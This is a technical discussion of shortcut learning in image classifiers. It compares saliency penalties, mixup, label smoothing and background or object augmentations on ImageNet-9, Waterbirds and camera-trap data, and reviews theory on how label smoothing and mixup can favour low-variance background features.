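| ImageNet-9 Original | 82.0 (0.7) | 82.5 (0.6) | 82.8 (1.7) | 82.9 (0.4) |
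| ImageNet-9 Mixed-Same | 71.0 (0.4) | 71.4 (1.6) | 72.1 (1.0) | 71.8 (0.7) |
| ImageNet-9 Mixed-Rand | 51.5 (0.4) | 52.4 (2.4) | 52.2 (1.7) | 52.5 (0.5) |
| ImageNet-9 Mixed-Next | 47.5 (0.6) | 48.5 (1.4) | 48.2 (1.8) | 48.5 (0.7) |
| *Background gap* | 19.5 | 19.0 | 19.9 | 19.3 |
| Waterbirds, usual pairings | 98.4 (0.1) | 98.4 (0.1) | 98.4 (0.0) | 98.4 (0.0) |
| Waterbirds, flipped pairings | 76.1 (0.4) | 77.6 (0.9) | 76.7 (1.5) | 78.7 (0.5) |
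| Camera traps, seen locations | 82.1 (1.9) | 86.6 (1.2) | 85.0 (0.5) | 81.2 (0.7) |
| Camera traps, unseen locations | 70.2 (1.2) | 72.2 (1.1) | 69.4 (1.7) | 67.8 (3.0) |

On ImageNet-9, the chosen settings were λ = 0.0001 for the saliency penalty, α = 0.2 for mixup and ε = 0.1 for label smoothing. On Waterbirds they were λ = 10, α = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, and on camera traps they were λ = 100, α = 0.2 and ε = 0.2.

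Many of these differences are small enough to come from the random seeds. If two methods have standard deviations s₁ and s₂ over three runs each, the difference between their averages has a standard error of √((s₁² + s₂²)/3). With so few runs, a difference needs to be roughly three standard errors, and sometimes more than four, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation at the usual 5% level. For the tests with changed backgrounds, the changes from ordinary training and their standard errors are:

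| Test images | Saliency penalty | Mixup | Label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9 Mixed-Rand | +0.9 ± 1.4 | +0.7 ± 1.0 | +1.0 ± 0.4 |
| Waterbirds, flipped pairings | +1.5 ± 0.6 | +0.6 ± 0.9 | +2.6 ± 0.4 |
| Camera traps, unseen locations | +2.0 ± 0.9 | −0.8 ± 1.2 | −2.4 ± 1.9 |

Only label smoothing's gain on flipped Waterbirds, at seven standard errors, clearly exceeds this noise. Its gain on Mixed-Rand is borderline. The saliency penalty's gains on Waterbirds and at unseen camera locations are suggestive, and more runs could confirm or overturn them. Every mixup effect is within one standard error of zero. The choice of test images adds error beyond that from random seeds. A different sample of 4,050 ImageNet-9 test images would typically shift an accuracy near 52% by about 0.8 points, though part of that shift would be common to all the methods.

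### ImageNet-9: slightly better networks, the same gap

Label smoothing raised accuracy by 0.8 to 1.0 points on every version of ImageNet-9, whether the background was original, matching, random or misleading. If the network had stopped using the background, accuracy would have risen more on Mixed-Rand than on Mixed-Same, but the background gap only fell from 19.5 to 19.3 points. The gap was 19.9 with mixup and 19.0 with the saliency penalty, and both changes are small compared with the variation of about two points between seeds in these two methods' Mixed-Rand accuracies. Xiao and colleagues removed the whole gap of 20 points by training on Mixed-Rand images. With ordinary training, their ResNet-50 scored 2.1 points higher on Mixed-Rand than the one Chang and colleagues trained, which is a larger difference than any between these methods.

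Chang and colleagues expected a network that relies less on backgrounds to lose accuracy on Original and Mixed-Same and gain accuracy on Mixed-Rand and Mixed-Next. They list the saliency penalty among the methods that fit this pattern, but average accuracy with the penalty rose on all four sets, by 0.4 to 1.0 points.

The small effect is more likely due to the chosen λ. At 0.0001, it was the smallest value they tried, seven powers of ten below the largest, and it may have left training almost unchanged. Their second measure of background use also differed little between the two networks. From Original images to Mixed-Next images, where the background comes from the *next* class, the probability given to that class rose by 10.1 percentage points under ordinary training and by 9.9 with the saliency penalty. This measure does not control for pasting, but both networks were tested on the same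 pasted images. The ImageNet-9 row is therefore weak evidence about how a stronger penalty would perform.

### Waterbirds: the gain from label smoothing

On Waterbirds, label smoothing raised accuracy on flipped pairings from 76.1% to 78.7% and left accuracy on the usual pairings at 98.4%. It used no masks, and its average was 1.1 points higher than that of the saliency penalty, which did use them. That difference is within the noise, so it is safer to conclude only that label smoothing did about as well or better.

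It is less clear which birds benefited, because Chang and colleagues do not report the groups separately. The flipped half of the test set holds 2,255 landbirds on water and 642 waterbirds on land, according to *SAGE*. A program that always answered "landbird" would score 77.8% on it, more than the network with ordinary training. A gain of 2.6 points means about 75 more correct images. If they were all landbirds, accuracy on landbirds over water rose by 3.3 points. If they were all waterbirds, accuracy on the minority group, waterbirds on land, rose by nearly 12 points. Answering "landbird" more often in general would also raise the flipped score, but it should lead to more errors on waterbirds on water, and the unchanged 98.4% shows no sign of this.

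The paper also reports each gain as a percentage of the score under ordinary training, which makes the gains look larger. Label smoothing's gain of 2.6 points becomes 3.4%, and the largest gain on flipped Waterbirds, 14.5 points, becomes 19%.

### Camera traps: gains at familiar locations

The saliency penalty did best of the three on the camera traps, but its gain was larger at locations in the training data. AUC rose by 4.5 points there, about 3.5 standard errors, and by 2.0 points at unseen locations. The gap between seen and unseen locations therefore grew from 11.9 points to 14.4. It also grew with mixup, to 15.6, and with label smoothing, to 13.4. If the penalty had mainly stopped the network from associating particular scenery with particular animals, AUC should have risen more at unseen locations than at seen ones, where that association still helps.

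One possible explanation is that the penalty acted as a general regulariser. The animals are often small, so the region outside their boxes is nearly the whole picture, and penalising it is much like penalising the entire input, as Drucker and Le Cun did in 1992. The training set is also small, and the network had neither pre-trained weights nor weight decay, so any regulariser had more room to help. Training with a penalty on the whole picture, or on randomly placed regions, would have shown whether the boxes mattered. Another explanation, which Chang and colleagues offer for similar results with their own methods, is that light and obstructions vary even at a single camera, so shortcuts can also fail from one day to another at a seen location. In that case, relying less on the background would help there too.

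With label smoothing, the score at unseen locations fell by 2.4 points, but the standard deviation was 3.0, so the drop could be due to chance. Still, the camera-trap results do not support the gain it had on Waterbirds. The two experiments differ in number of classes, pre-training and metric, so no single difference obviously explains why the gain became a loss.

### Removing the object or replacing the background

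Chang and colleagues make new training images from the same masks or boxes that a saliency penalty uses. A *counterfactual* image keeps the background and covers the object, and an extra loss, −log(1 − pᵧ), trains the network not to assign it the original class y. They first tried training the network to give all classes equal probability on these images, but this did little to remove the shortcut. A *factual* image keeps the object and its label but replaces the background, and the network trains on it with ordinary cross-entropy.

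To cover the object, they tried plain grey, random noise, the region's own pixels shuffled, tiles of the surrounding background, and *inpainting*, where a generative network fills the hole with plausible scenery. To replace the background, they tried noise, shuffled pixels, backgrounds from other images, and an adversarial perturbation of the background pixels. On ImageNet-9 they left out backgrounds from other images because the test sets are built the same way, which would have made the comparison unfair. The counterfactual images there use boxes instead of outlines, because a fish-shaped hole would still show that the object was a fish.

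| Added training images | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Mixed-Next | Background gap | Waterbirds, usual | Waterbirds, flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 82.0 | 71.0 | 51.5 | 47.5 | 19.5 | 98.4 | 76.1 |
| Object inpainted | 80.5 | 68.7 | 53.3 | 50.0 | 15.4 | 95.2 | 85.6 |
| Object covered with tiles | 81.9 | 58.8 | 46.5 | 45.9 | 12.3 | 96.1 | 81.6 |
| Background shuffled | 83.5 | 73.8 | 57.1 | 53.3 | 16.7 | 98.4 | 79.6 |
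| Background replaced by noise | 83.2 | 73.9 | 56.4 | 53.0 | 17.5 | 98.4 | 80.7 |

Inpainting away the object changed accuracy as one would expect if the network relied less on the background. On ImageNet-9, accuracy fell by 1.5 points on Original and 2.3 on Mixed-Same, and rose by 1.8 on Mixed-Rand and 2.5 on Mixed-Next. The changes were larger on Waterbirds, where accuracy fell by 3.2 points on the usual pairings and rose by 9.5 on the flipped ones. The standard deviations on Waterbirds are 0.1 and 0.3, so neither change is noise. From these figures, inpainting raises average accuracy only when more than a quarter of the birds are on the other kind's background. At the training set's share of 5%, average accuracy would drop from 97.3% to 94.7%.

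Part of the trade-off may be specific to having two classes. When "not a waterbird" means "landbird", the counterfactual loss trains the network to predict "landbird" for an empty lake, which reverses the original shortcut. In the made-up calculation from the first section, with the bird's contribution to the lead fixed at 1, the average cross-entropy is lowest when the background adds about 2.2 for its usual class. Including the counterfactual loss changes the best contribution to about −0.45, so water would count slightly against waterbird. The real network remained more accurate on the usual pairings than on the flipped ones, so it did not go that far. It may have learned to treat a picture without any bird as a separate case. On ImageNet-9, which has nine classes, the loss lowers only the probability of the missing object's class, and the other eight share the rest, which may be why the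 effect was smaller there.

Shuffling the background pixels, by contrast, raised accuracy on all four ImageNet-9 sets, by 1.5, 2.8, 5.6 and 5.8 points in the order of the table. The gain on Original is borderline given the noise, but the other three far exceed it. On Waterbirds, noise backgrounds added 4.6 points on flipped pairings without lowering accuracy on the usual ones. Chang and colleagues had not expected an improvement on Original images, where the background helps, and suggest that the extra pictures of each object taught the network more about the objects.

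Their measure of next-class probability supports this explanation. That probability rose by 9.2 points with shuffled backgrounds and 7.4 with inpainted objects, compared with 10.1 for ordinary training. The network trained with shuffled backgrounds therefore reacted more strongly to a misleading background than the one trained with inpainted objects, but it was still 3.3 points more accurate on Mixed-Next because it recognised the object better.

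How the program fills the hole matters a great deal. Covering the object with tiles gives the smallest background gap of the five rows, but mainly because accuracy on Mixed-Same fell by 12.2 points. This may be because the backgrounds of the mixed test images also consist of tiles. If the network learned to treat tiled scenery as evidence against the class usually found there, it would avoid predicting the class that the background suggests. In Mixed-Same that is the correct class, so accuracy should fall most there, less on Mixed-Rand and least on Mixed-Next. The results fit this pattern, with drops of 5.0 points on Mixed-Rand and 1.6 on Mixed-Next. Accuracy on the original images, which contain no tiles, barely changed.

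On Waterbirds, covering the bird with noise or with shuffled pixels lowered flipped accuracy, to 73.2% and 71.7%. The network may have learned to recognise the artificial patch. Adversarial backgrounds lowered it further, to 69.3%, and made almost no difference on Mixed-Rand. At unseen camera locations they gave the best average of any single augmentation, 71.9% with a standard deviation of 1.8, but none of the augmentations differed from ordinary training there by more than random variation. Chang and colleagues recommend trying several fillings on each dataset, with shuffled or noise backgrounds as the first choice.

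Since 2021, Roder and Schweighofer have rerun the method on Waterbirds and found worst-group accuracies of 85.7% with the minority groups in the training set and 79.1% without them.

All of this requires masks or boxes. Chang and colleagues found that the advantage of their methods grew with the number of training images, up to the full set of roughly 45,000 ImageNet-9 images with boxes. The advantage shrank when they added ImageNet photographs without boxes. They attribute this to the fixed number of altered images, although ordinary training also makes fewer errors with extra photographs, which leaves less for their methods to correct. For datasets without annotation, they suggest taking masks from a pre-trained segmentation network.

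### Adding the saliency penalty to altered images

Chang and colleagues also combined the saliency penalty with their own methods, and concluded that the three approaches improve accuracy in different ways. Their results support this well for the two kinds of altered image. On Waterbirds, accuracy on flipped pairings was 85.6% with inpainted objects alone, 80.7% with noise backgrounds alone and 89.6% with both. On Mixed-Rand, inpainted objects and shuffled backgrounds together reached 58.2%, only slightly more than the 57.1% from shuffling alone.

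For the penalty itself, the evidence is weaker:

| Dataset and test images | Altered images | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9 Mixed-Rand | object inpainted | 53.3 (0.2) | 53.2 (0.8) |
| ImageNet-9 Mixed-Rand | background shuffled | 57.1 (0.8) | 57.1 (0.9) |
| ImageNet-9 Mixed-Rand | both | 58.2 (1.7) | 58.0 (1.2) |
| Waterbirds, flipped | object inpainted and noise background | 89.6 (0.7) | 90.6 (0.0) |
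| Camera traps, unseen | object covered with tiles | 70.4 (2.8) | 74.0 (1.0) |
| Camera traps, unseen | background shuffled | 70.8 (1.9) | 73.2 (2.3) |
| Camera traps, unseen | both | 72.3 (2.1) | 73.2 (1.1) |

On ImageNet-9 the saliency penalty made no difference. On Waterbirds it added 1.0 point, a gain too small to distinguish from noise with three runs. Averages were consistently higher only on the camera traps. At unseen locations, the only clear improvement came from combining tiles with the penalty, which reached 74.0%, about four standard errors above ordinary training. Because this was the best result among more than a dozen methods and combinations, a repeat experiment would probably find a smaller gain. The combination is also not clearly better than the penalty alone, which reached 72.2%. At seen locations, the penalty with shuffled backgrounds reached 88.5%, up from 82.1%.

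### What happens to saliency overlap under strong penalties

A saliency penalty is meant to make the network depend on the object, and we can check directly whether the network's saliency maps changed. Chang and colleagues used DeepLiftShap, which attributes a network's output to individual pixels by comparing the image with reference images. They ranked each image's pixels by the size of the attribution and compared the ranking with the object's mask. For any cut-off in the ranking, *precision* is the share of selected pixels that belong to the object, and *recall* is the share of the object's pixels that are selected. They measured saliency overlap as the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR). The training methods ranked in a similar order when plain input gradients were used instead of DeepLiftShap.

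The expected AUPR of a random ranking is about the fraction of the image that the object fills. This is why AUPR is below 10% on the camera traps, where the animals are small, but above 48% on the other datasets. AUPR values should therefore be compared only on the same test images.

In the following table, "changed" means Mixed-Next for ImageNet-9, flipped pairings for Waterbirds and unseen locations for the camera traps. For the camera traps, the accuracy columns give AUC.

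| Dataset and penalty | Overlap, ordinary images | Accuracy, ordinary images | Overlap, changed backgrounds | Accuracy, changed backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9, none | 56.7 (0.8) | 82.0 (0.7) | 58.2 (0.5) | 47.5 (0.6) |
| ImageNet-9, λ = 0.0001 | 56.0 (1.6) | 82.5 (0.6) | 58.8 (0.5) | 48.5 (1.4) |
| ImageNet-9, λ = 100 | 60.5 (0.7) | 80.8 (0.6) | 61.2 (0.4) | 45.9 (1.2) |
| Waterbirds, none | 56.2 (0.4) | 98.4 (0.1) | 48.8 (1.0) | 76.1 (0.4) |
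| Waterbirds, λ = 10 | 60.3 (0.7) | 98.4 (0.1) | 55.0 (0.7) | 77.6 (0.9) |
| Waterbirds, λ = 1,000 | 62.0 (0.4) | 97.6 (0.1) | 57.7 (0.9) | 72.4 (1.1) |
| Camera traps, none | 5.7 (0.1) | 82.1 (1.9) | 7.2 (0.0) | 70.2 (1.2) |
| Camera traps, λ = 100 | 6.4 (0.5) | 86.6 (1.2) | 7.5 (0.3) | 72.2 (1.1) |
| Camera traps, λ = 10,000 | 6.5 (0.8) | 78.8 (15.8) | 7.6 (0.5) | 69.4 (7.8) |

On Waterbirds, a penalty of λ = 1,000 raised the overlap on flipped images by 8.9 points and lowered accuracy on the same images by 3.7 points. Both changes are much larger than the noise. On ImageNet-9, λ = 100 raised the overlap on Mixed-Next by 3.0 points, while accuracy fell by 1.6 points there and by 1.2 on Original. Each fall is only about two standard errors, but there is no evidence of an improvement. The drop in accuracy from Original to Mixed-Next was also nearly unchanged, at 34.9 points with the penalty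 and 34.5 without it. On the camera traps, the standard deviations at λ = 10,000 are very large, which is consistent with two normal runs and one that largely failed.

Smaller logits can't explain the higher overlap, because AUPR depends only on the order of the pixels, and shrinking every attribution by the same factor doesn't change that order. By this measure, the penalty must have increased the object's importance relative to the background. But if the Waterbirds network had stopped using the background, its accuracy on flipped images should have risen. One possible explanation, from Heo and colleagues' analysis, is that small gradients do not guarantee a small response to a whole new background. A very strong penalty may also interfere with learning to recognise the bird. A convolutional network applies the same filters to all parts of a picture, so it may struggle to respond to feathers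 while ignoring similar textures just outside the outline. The published figures do not distinguish between these explanations.

Accuracy can also improve with almost no change in overlap. Inpainting away the birds raised flipped accuracy from 76.1% to 85.6%, but the overlap on those images was 48.4%, against 48.8% for ordinary training. On Mixed-Next, saliency maps gave little basis for choosing between the network trained with shuffled backgrounds and the one trained with λ = 100. Their overlaps were 61.6% and 61.2%, but their accuracies were 53.3% and 45.9%.

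Across all the networks they trained, Chang and colleagues found only a weak relation between overlap and accuracy, measured by R², the share of the variation in accuracy that a linear fit on overlap accounts for. With changed backgrounds, R² was 0.4 on ImageNet-9 Mixed-Next, 0.08 on flipped Waterbirds and 0.16 at unseen camera locations. On ordinary images, it was only 0.004 on Waterbirds and 0.07 at seen locations, and there was no positive relation on ImageNet-9 Original. Viviano and colleagues had already reported a similar result on medical images. The R² values also depend on which networks are included. On Mixed-Next, networks with a very strong saliency penalty or a strong adversarial perturbation are outliers with high overlap and low accuracy, and excluding them would make the relation look stronger.

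## Why label smoothing and mixup can favour a shortcut

In Chang and colleagues' experiments, neither label smoothing nor mixup narrowed the background gap on ImageNet-9, and label smoothing's gain on Waterbirds did not carry over to the camera-trap images. Both methods can even make a classifier rely more on the background in some settings. Chidambaram and Ge prove this for linear models with two classes. Under their assumptions, both methods move nearly all the weight to the feature that varies least within a class, such as a background that looks the same in every picture of that class, even when another feature separates the classes better.

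### A steady background and a varying object

Chidambaram and Ge label the two classes y = +1 and y = −1 and split each image's input coordinates into two groups. The *low-variance feature* has nearly the same values in all images of a class, while the *high-variance feature* differs from image to image. Either could be the shortcut, but the relevant case here is one where the shortcut is a steady background and the object varies.

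In a small example that fits their assumptions, the background always has the value 0.1y, while the object has the value y or 3y with equal chance, as if some birds filled more of the picture than others. For a linear classifier with background weight b and object weight a, the true class's lead over the other class, called the *margin*, is 0.1b + a for the fainter objects and 0.1b + 3a for the stronger ones. The classifier is right whenever the margin is positive.

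The result for ordinary training assumes that for every direction of length 1 among the low-variance coordinates, some direction of length 1 among the high-variance coordinates gives practically every image a larger margin. The example meets this assumption because an object weight of 1 gives a margin of at least 1, while a background weight of 1 gives only 0.1.

With weight decay of strength β, written as (β/2)‖w‖², the cross-entropy has a single best solution, and Chidambaram and Ge prove that at least half of its squared weight lies on the high-variance feature, here the object. If more than half lay on the background, moving some of it to the object without changing the total squared weight would raise every margin at the same penalty, so the original solution could not have been the best.

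Without weight decay there is no best solution, because doubling the weights of a classifier that gets every image right always lowers the loss. Gradient descent on a linear model approaches the direction of the *max-margin solution*, the smallest weights that give every image a margin of at least 1. The bound of one half holds for this solution too. In the example, the max-margin solution is b = 0.10 and a = 0.99. Each image raises the object weight 10 or 30 times as much as it changes the background weight, so gradient descent from zero never gives the background more than a tenth of the object's weight.

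### Why a constant margin minimises the smoothed loss

With two classes, label smoothing adds a simple term to the cross-entropy of an image with margin m:

log(1 + e⁻ᵐ) + (ε/2)m

For ε = 0.2, this loss is lowest at m = ln 9, about 2.2, and rises on both sides. The average loss is therefore lowest when *every* image has a margin of 2.2. Only the weights a = 0 and b = 22, which use the background alone, give every image that margin. Using the object alone can't, because its margins differ by a factor of three.

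Both classifiers are perfectly accurate on the training data. Flipping the background changes its value to −0.1y. The smoothed classifier then gets every image wrong, with a margin of −2.2 on each, while the max-margin classifier still gets every image right, with margins of 0.98 and 2.96.

The general proof uses the same idea. The smoothed loss is strictly convex in the margin, meaning that its graph curves upwards everywhere, so by Jensen's inequality the average loss over varying margins is higher than the loss at their average. Over any limited range of margins, the difference is at least a constant times their variance. In the example, an object with an average margin of 2.2 has margins of 1.1 and 3.3 and an average loss of 0.382, while the constant background has a loss of 0.325 at the same average margin. Chidambaram and Ge conclude that the weight on the object goes to zero as the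 background becomes perfectly steady. This holds for any ε between 0 and 1 and doesn't need the separability assumption. The background only has to differ between the classes on average, and the object has to vary in every direction.

Ordinary cross-entropy has the same curvature as the smoothed loss at each margin, so it also penalises variation at a given average margin. But training can shrink that penalty by increasing the weights. Multiplying the object weight by five gives margins of 5.5 and 16.5, and the ordinary loss then averages only 0.002. The background would need a weight of 55 to reach a margin of even 5.5. Label smoothing prevents training from shrinking the penalty this way because very large margins raise the smoothed loss.

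For mixup, the inequality applies separately to each mixing weight t and each pair of labels. Suppose a mixed image combines a positive-class image with weight 0.7 and a negative-class image with weight 0.3. Its background value is always 0.04, but its object value can be −0.2, 0.4, 1.2 or 1.8, depending on which objects are strong. At −0.2, a classifier that uses only the object favours the negative class, although the target for the positive class is 0.7. The background therefore indicates t more consistently than the object does.

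The mixup proof needs an extra step because a linear model can't match the best prediction for every mixing weight t at once. Chidambaram and Ge show that some classifier using only the low-variance feature reaches the lower bound from Jensen's inequality. Their theorem covers every symmetric distribution of t that mixes images, including Beta(α, α) for any positive α.

Both theorems describe the minimum of the loss, which training may take a very long time to reach. In the example, when gradient descent starts from zero with label smoothing, no weight decay and a learning rate of 0.1, the object weight settles near 1 within about a hundred steps. The background weight then rises slowly. The classifier gets its first flipped image wrong after roughly 15,000 steps and gets them all wrong after 35,000, so early stopping could prevent the effect from showing at all. An optimiser such as Adam,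 which rescales the steps for each weight, would probably increase the background weight much sooner.

### Adding weight decay to label smoothing

The theorems compare label smoothing or mixup without weight decay to ordinary training with it, but in practice people often combine these methods with weight decay. The background-only solution has a smoothed loss of 0.325, while the best object-only solution has a higher one of 0.381. Weight decay adds about 241β to the loss of the background-only solution, which has a squared weight of 483, but only 0.52β to that of the object-only solution, which has a weight of 1.02. Once β exceeds about 0.00023, the object-only solution has the lower total loss.

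The best solution at a given β uses both features. Setting the derivatives of the total loss to zero gives these weights:

| Weight decay β | Background weight | Object weight | Errors after flipping the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.0 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.0001 | 14.8 | 0.30 | 100% |
| 0.0005 | 7.0 | 0.65 | 50% |
| 0.001 | 4.3 | 0.79 | 0% |

Up to about 0.00017, the classifier gets every flipped image wrong. From there to about 0.00054, it gets the strong objects right and the faint ones wrong, and above that it gets everything right. Chidambaram and Ge make a similar point without numbers. Constant predictions may require very large weights, so they may no longer be the best choice when the weights are limited.

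Common settings such as 0.0001 and 0.0005 fall on the wrong side of the upper threshold, but the thresholds depend on how strong the background signal is. A fainter background needs a larger weight, so a smaller β is enough to suppress it. If the background were as strong as the fainter objects, with the value y, its weight would be 2.2 and the penalty only 2.4β, so moderate weight decay would hardly discourage its use. At a background value of 10y, even the max-margin solution relies on the background and misclassifies every flipped image. Weight decay suppresses faint features whether they are shortcuts or core features, so it protects against a shortcut only when the shortcut is faint compared with the object.

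This is a reason for anyone already using label smoothing to tune ε and β together, on images with changed backgrounds. Chang and colleagues used weight decay on ImageNet-9 and Waterbirds but not on the camera-trap images, where label smoothing lowered the average score. That fits the example, though the drop was within the noise and the datasets differ in many other ways.

### More classes and deeper networks

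Chidambaram and Ge also derive bounds for any number of classes and any model g, including a deep network. For label smoothing, the bound is

loss(g) ≥ lowest possible loss + C Σᵧ P(y) Var(g(X) | y)

Here P(y) is the share of class y, g(X) is the list of predicted probabilities, and C is a positive constant. The mixup version uses the variance of the predictions among mixed images with the same two labels and the same t. In both cases, a model can get close to the lowest possible loss only if its predictions vary little within a class.

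These bounds are much weaker than the linear theorems because they concern the variance of the output, and a deep network can turn a varying object into a constant output. In the two-feature example, a hidden unit that computes tanh(10 × object) outputs almost exactly y for both faint and strong objects. The network could reach a margin of 2.2 with that unit alone, using a tenth of the weight that the background needs. The bounds also don't describe the path that training takes or show which feature a network uses. A classifier that recognised every bird perfectly and ignored the water could satisfy them just as well as one that recognised the water and ignored the birds.

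On ordinary photographs, low variance often goes with better accuracy. Chidambaram and Ge trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which are collections of small pictures with 10 and 100 classes. All the runs used weight decay. These are the ResNet-18 results, averaged over five runs:

| Training | CIFAR-10 error (%) | CIFAR-10 activation variance | CIFAR-100 error (%) | CIFAR-100 activation variance |
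|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay only | 8.40 | 198 | 31.59 | 673 |
| With label smoothing | 7.96 | 33 | 28.55 | 55 |
| With mixup | 5.90 | 18 | 26.83 | 82 |

Both methods sharply reduced activation variance, the variation in the network's last hidden layer, but the results were less consistent in larger networks. In ResNet-101 on CIFAR-10, average activation variance rose from 491 to 2,280 with label smoothing and to 1,701 with mixup, with very large differences between runs. The bounds concern only the variance of the output probabilities, which fell in every case. Label smoothing lowered ResNet-101's output variance on CIFAR-10 but not its error (6.90%, compared with 6.87% without it), so fewer mistakes can't fully explain the steadier predictions.

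Chidambaram and Ge suggest that standard photo collections contain low-variance features that generalise well. A stop sign, for example, looks much the same against different backgrounds. On such images, the theory would predict that label smoothing *helps* a classifier ignore the background.

### A coded pixel and dark coloured backgrounds

To test the harmful case, Chidambaram and Ge planted shortcuts in two sets of training images. For the first experiment, they used airplanes and automobiles from CIFAR-10 (10,000 training images) and apples and aquarium fish from CIFAR-100 (1,000 training images). They standardised the pixel values and replaced the red value of the top-left pixel with 0.1 for one class and −0.1 for the other. That number identifies the class perfectly, but because it is small, a classifier needs a large weight to use it. The test images kept their natural pixel values.

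They trained logistic regression, a linear classifier, for 100 passes through the data with Adam. For each method they tried 20 evenly spaced settings, from 0 to 0.1 for weight decay, 0 to 0.75 for label smoothing's ε and 0 to 8 for mixup's α, with five runs at each setting. Test error was high at every setting of label smoothing and mixup, and much lower at every non-zero weight decay. The models trained with label smoothing or mixup did poorly because they had learned to use the coded pixel and little else, as their weights confirmed. The pattern was the same for code sizes between 0.00001 and 0.1.

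In the test images, that pixel has a typical size of about 1 after standardisation, ten times the size of the code. A model with a large weight on that pixel therefore has a lot of noise added to its prediction, and it also leaves out the rest of the picture. This makes the test harsher than one that simply removes the shortcut.

The second experiment is closer to a background shift. In the training images, Chidambaram and Ge filled the background of each handwritten MNIST digit with a dark colour that identified its class. The colour values were at most 16 out of 255, so the backgrounds were hard to tell apart by eye. In the test images, they assigned the same colours to different digits. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 2,048 units over the same ranges of settings as before. As in the first experiment, label smoothing and mixup had high test error throughout, while weight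 decay had much lower error at every non-zero strength.

Weight decay succeeded only when the backgrounds were dark, while label smoothing and mixup failed on brighter backgrounds too. Weight decay's dependence on dark backgrounds matches the two-feature example, where it helps only against a faint background. Most natural backgrounds are not faint, so weight decay's success on these digits is weak evidence that it would help with backgrounds such as forests and lakes.

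Ordinary training without weight decay, the starting point of every sweep, also failed in both experiments. This weakens the claim that label smoothing and mixup *caused* the failure. The classifier already relied on the shortcut without them, and adding them did not correct this, whereas adding weight decay did. The corollary about the max-margin solution gives reason to expect better from plain training only if the natural pixels separate the classes better than the code does. A linear rule on raw pixels may not separate 10,000 airplanes and automobiles at all.

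Chidambaram and Ge also combined label smoothing and mixup with weight decay of 0.0005, and this made no difference. That doesn't rule out the switch in the two-feature example, because the weight decay may have been too weak. Their weight decay sweep used 20 evenly spaced values from 0 to 0.1, so its smallest non-zero value was about 0.005, ten times as strong. Sweeping both settings together would show whether a stronger penalty changes the result.

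### Photographs with varying backgrounds

In both experiments the shortcut never varied within a class, whereas backgrounds in photographs do vary. A lake can be blue, grey or full of reeds, and the training sets usually include some images whose background is unusual for their class. Chidambaram and Ge found that their results on synthetic data still held with a small amount of noise in the low-variance feature, but the variation in photographs is much larger.

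Exceptions alone change the two-feature example considerably. Suppose the background has the wrong sign in 5% of the training images, as in Waterbirds, whether the object is faint or strong. With ε = 0.2 and no weight decay, the lowest smoothed loss is now 0.405 for the background alone and still 0.381 for the object alone. The best combination has a background weight of 9.1 and an object weight of 0.63. It classifies half of the flipped images correctly, whereas the classifier trained without exceptions got none right. Weight decay of 0.00017, about a third of what was necessary before, would be enough to get them all right. Label smoothing still does harm here, because the max-margin solution for the same data ignores the background altogether.

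So exceptions weaken the predicted harm but don't reverse it, whereas Chang and colleagues measured a gain on flipped Waterbirds. The gain may arise because birds vary less than backgrounds, in which case the same theorem would predict that label smoothing favours the bird. The relevant variance is in the features a pre-trained network computes, since the same gull in two poses can have very different pixels but similar features. Measuring how much bird and background features vary within each class would test this explanation. Early stopping could also explain the gain, because it may have ended training long before the smoothed loss reached its minimum. On ImageNet-9, label smoothing raised accuracy about equally on all the test sets, so there is no sign of the predicted harm or its reverse.

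Chidambaram and Ge acknowledge that they tested the theory only in small experiments, and call for larger ones. For now, the theory shows that label smoothing and mixup can increase reliance on a shortcut. This is most likely when the shortcut barely varies, like a watermark or a hospital's mark in the corner of every scan, and less likely when it varies, like a landscape.

### When mixup learns several features

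Two earlier papers seem to suggest the opposite, because they prove that mixup can learn features that ordinary training misses. *Provably Learning Diverse Features in Multi-View Data with Midpoint Mixup* (Chidambaram, Wang and colleagues, 2022) studies images in which each class has two features of its own, either of which is enough to recognise it. The two features' strengths add up to a constant, so when one is strong the other is weak. In the simplest version, the strengths are r and 1 − r, with r between 0.1 and 0.9.

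They analyse *midpoint mixup*, which fixes t at one half. For a two-layer convolutional network with many classes, they prove that ordinary training learns only one of the two features for nearly every class, while midpoint mixup learns both for every class. A feature counts as learned if the network still classifies the image correctly with the other feature removed. In ordinary training, whichever feature starts slightly ahead grows faster. Once it is strong enough to classify the training images, the gradients become too small for the other to catch up.

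Variance explains why mixup behaves differently. If a classifier gives both features the weight c, its output is cr + c(1 − r) = c for every image. If it used only the first feature, its output would vary between 0.1c and 0.9c. The prediction that varies least here uses both features, which agrees with the later theorems.

Chidambaram and colleagues tested this with ResNet-18 on three image collections. They attached to each training image a second picture from another class, always the same class for a given label, in extra colour channels. They scaled the real image by a random share between 0 and 1 and the attached picture by the remainder. In the test images the extra channels were empty. These are the test errors in per cent, averaged over five runs:

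| Training | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 16.55 | 27.77 | 69.28 |
| Midpoint mixup | 14.84 | 22.29 | 53.61 |
| Mixup with α = 1 | 9.66 | 18.52 | 53.42 |

Mixup clearly helped the networks learn more than the shortcut, which here is the attached picture. But the test removes the shortcut instead of reversing it. A network that has learned both features can pass such a test and still fail when the background is typical of a different class, as Kirichenko and colleagues found on Waterbirds.

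The result also depends on the coupling between the two features. Photographs have a similar coupling, because a smaller object leaves more room for the background. If the influence of the object and the background each grew in proportion to its area, mixup might encourage a network to use both. That would help the network classify small objects on familiar backgrounds, but not necessarily on flipped ones.

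Zou, Cao and colleagues (2023) consider a rare feature instead in *The Benefits of Mixup for Feature Learning*. Each image contains either a common feature of its class or a rare one, much as most cows in a collection might be brown and a few black. The rest of the image is noise, including weak traces of the common features of both classes. They prove that ordinary training of a two-layer network memorises the noise in the few rare images and never learns the rare feature, so the network keeps making errors on new images that contain that feature. Mixup blends each rare image with many common ones, so the network learns the two features together and its test error falls almost to zero.

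Most of this benefit arises early in training. When Zou and colleagues switched mixup off partway through training, test error was about the same as with mixup throughout, or lower. They also found that mixing images and labels in independent random proportions still gave a substantial gain over ordinary training with ResNet-18 and VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. So the benefit can't come only from making the network's output change linearly between images, the original argument for mixup.

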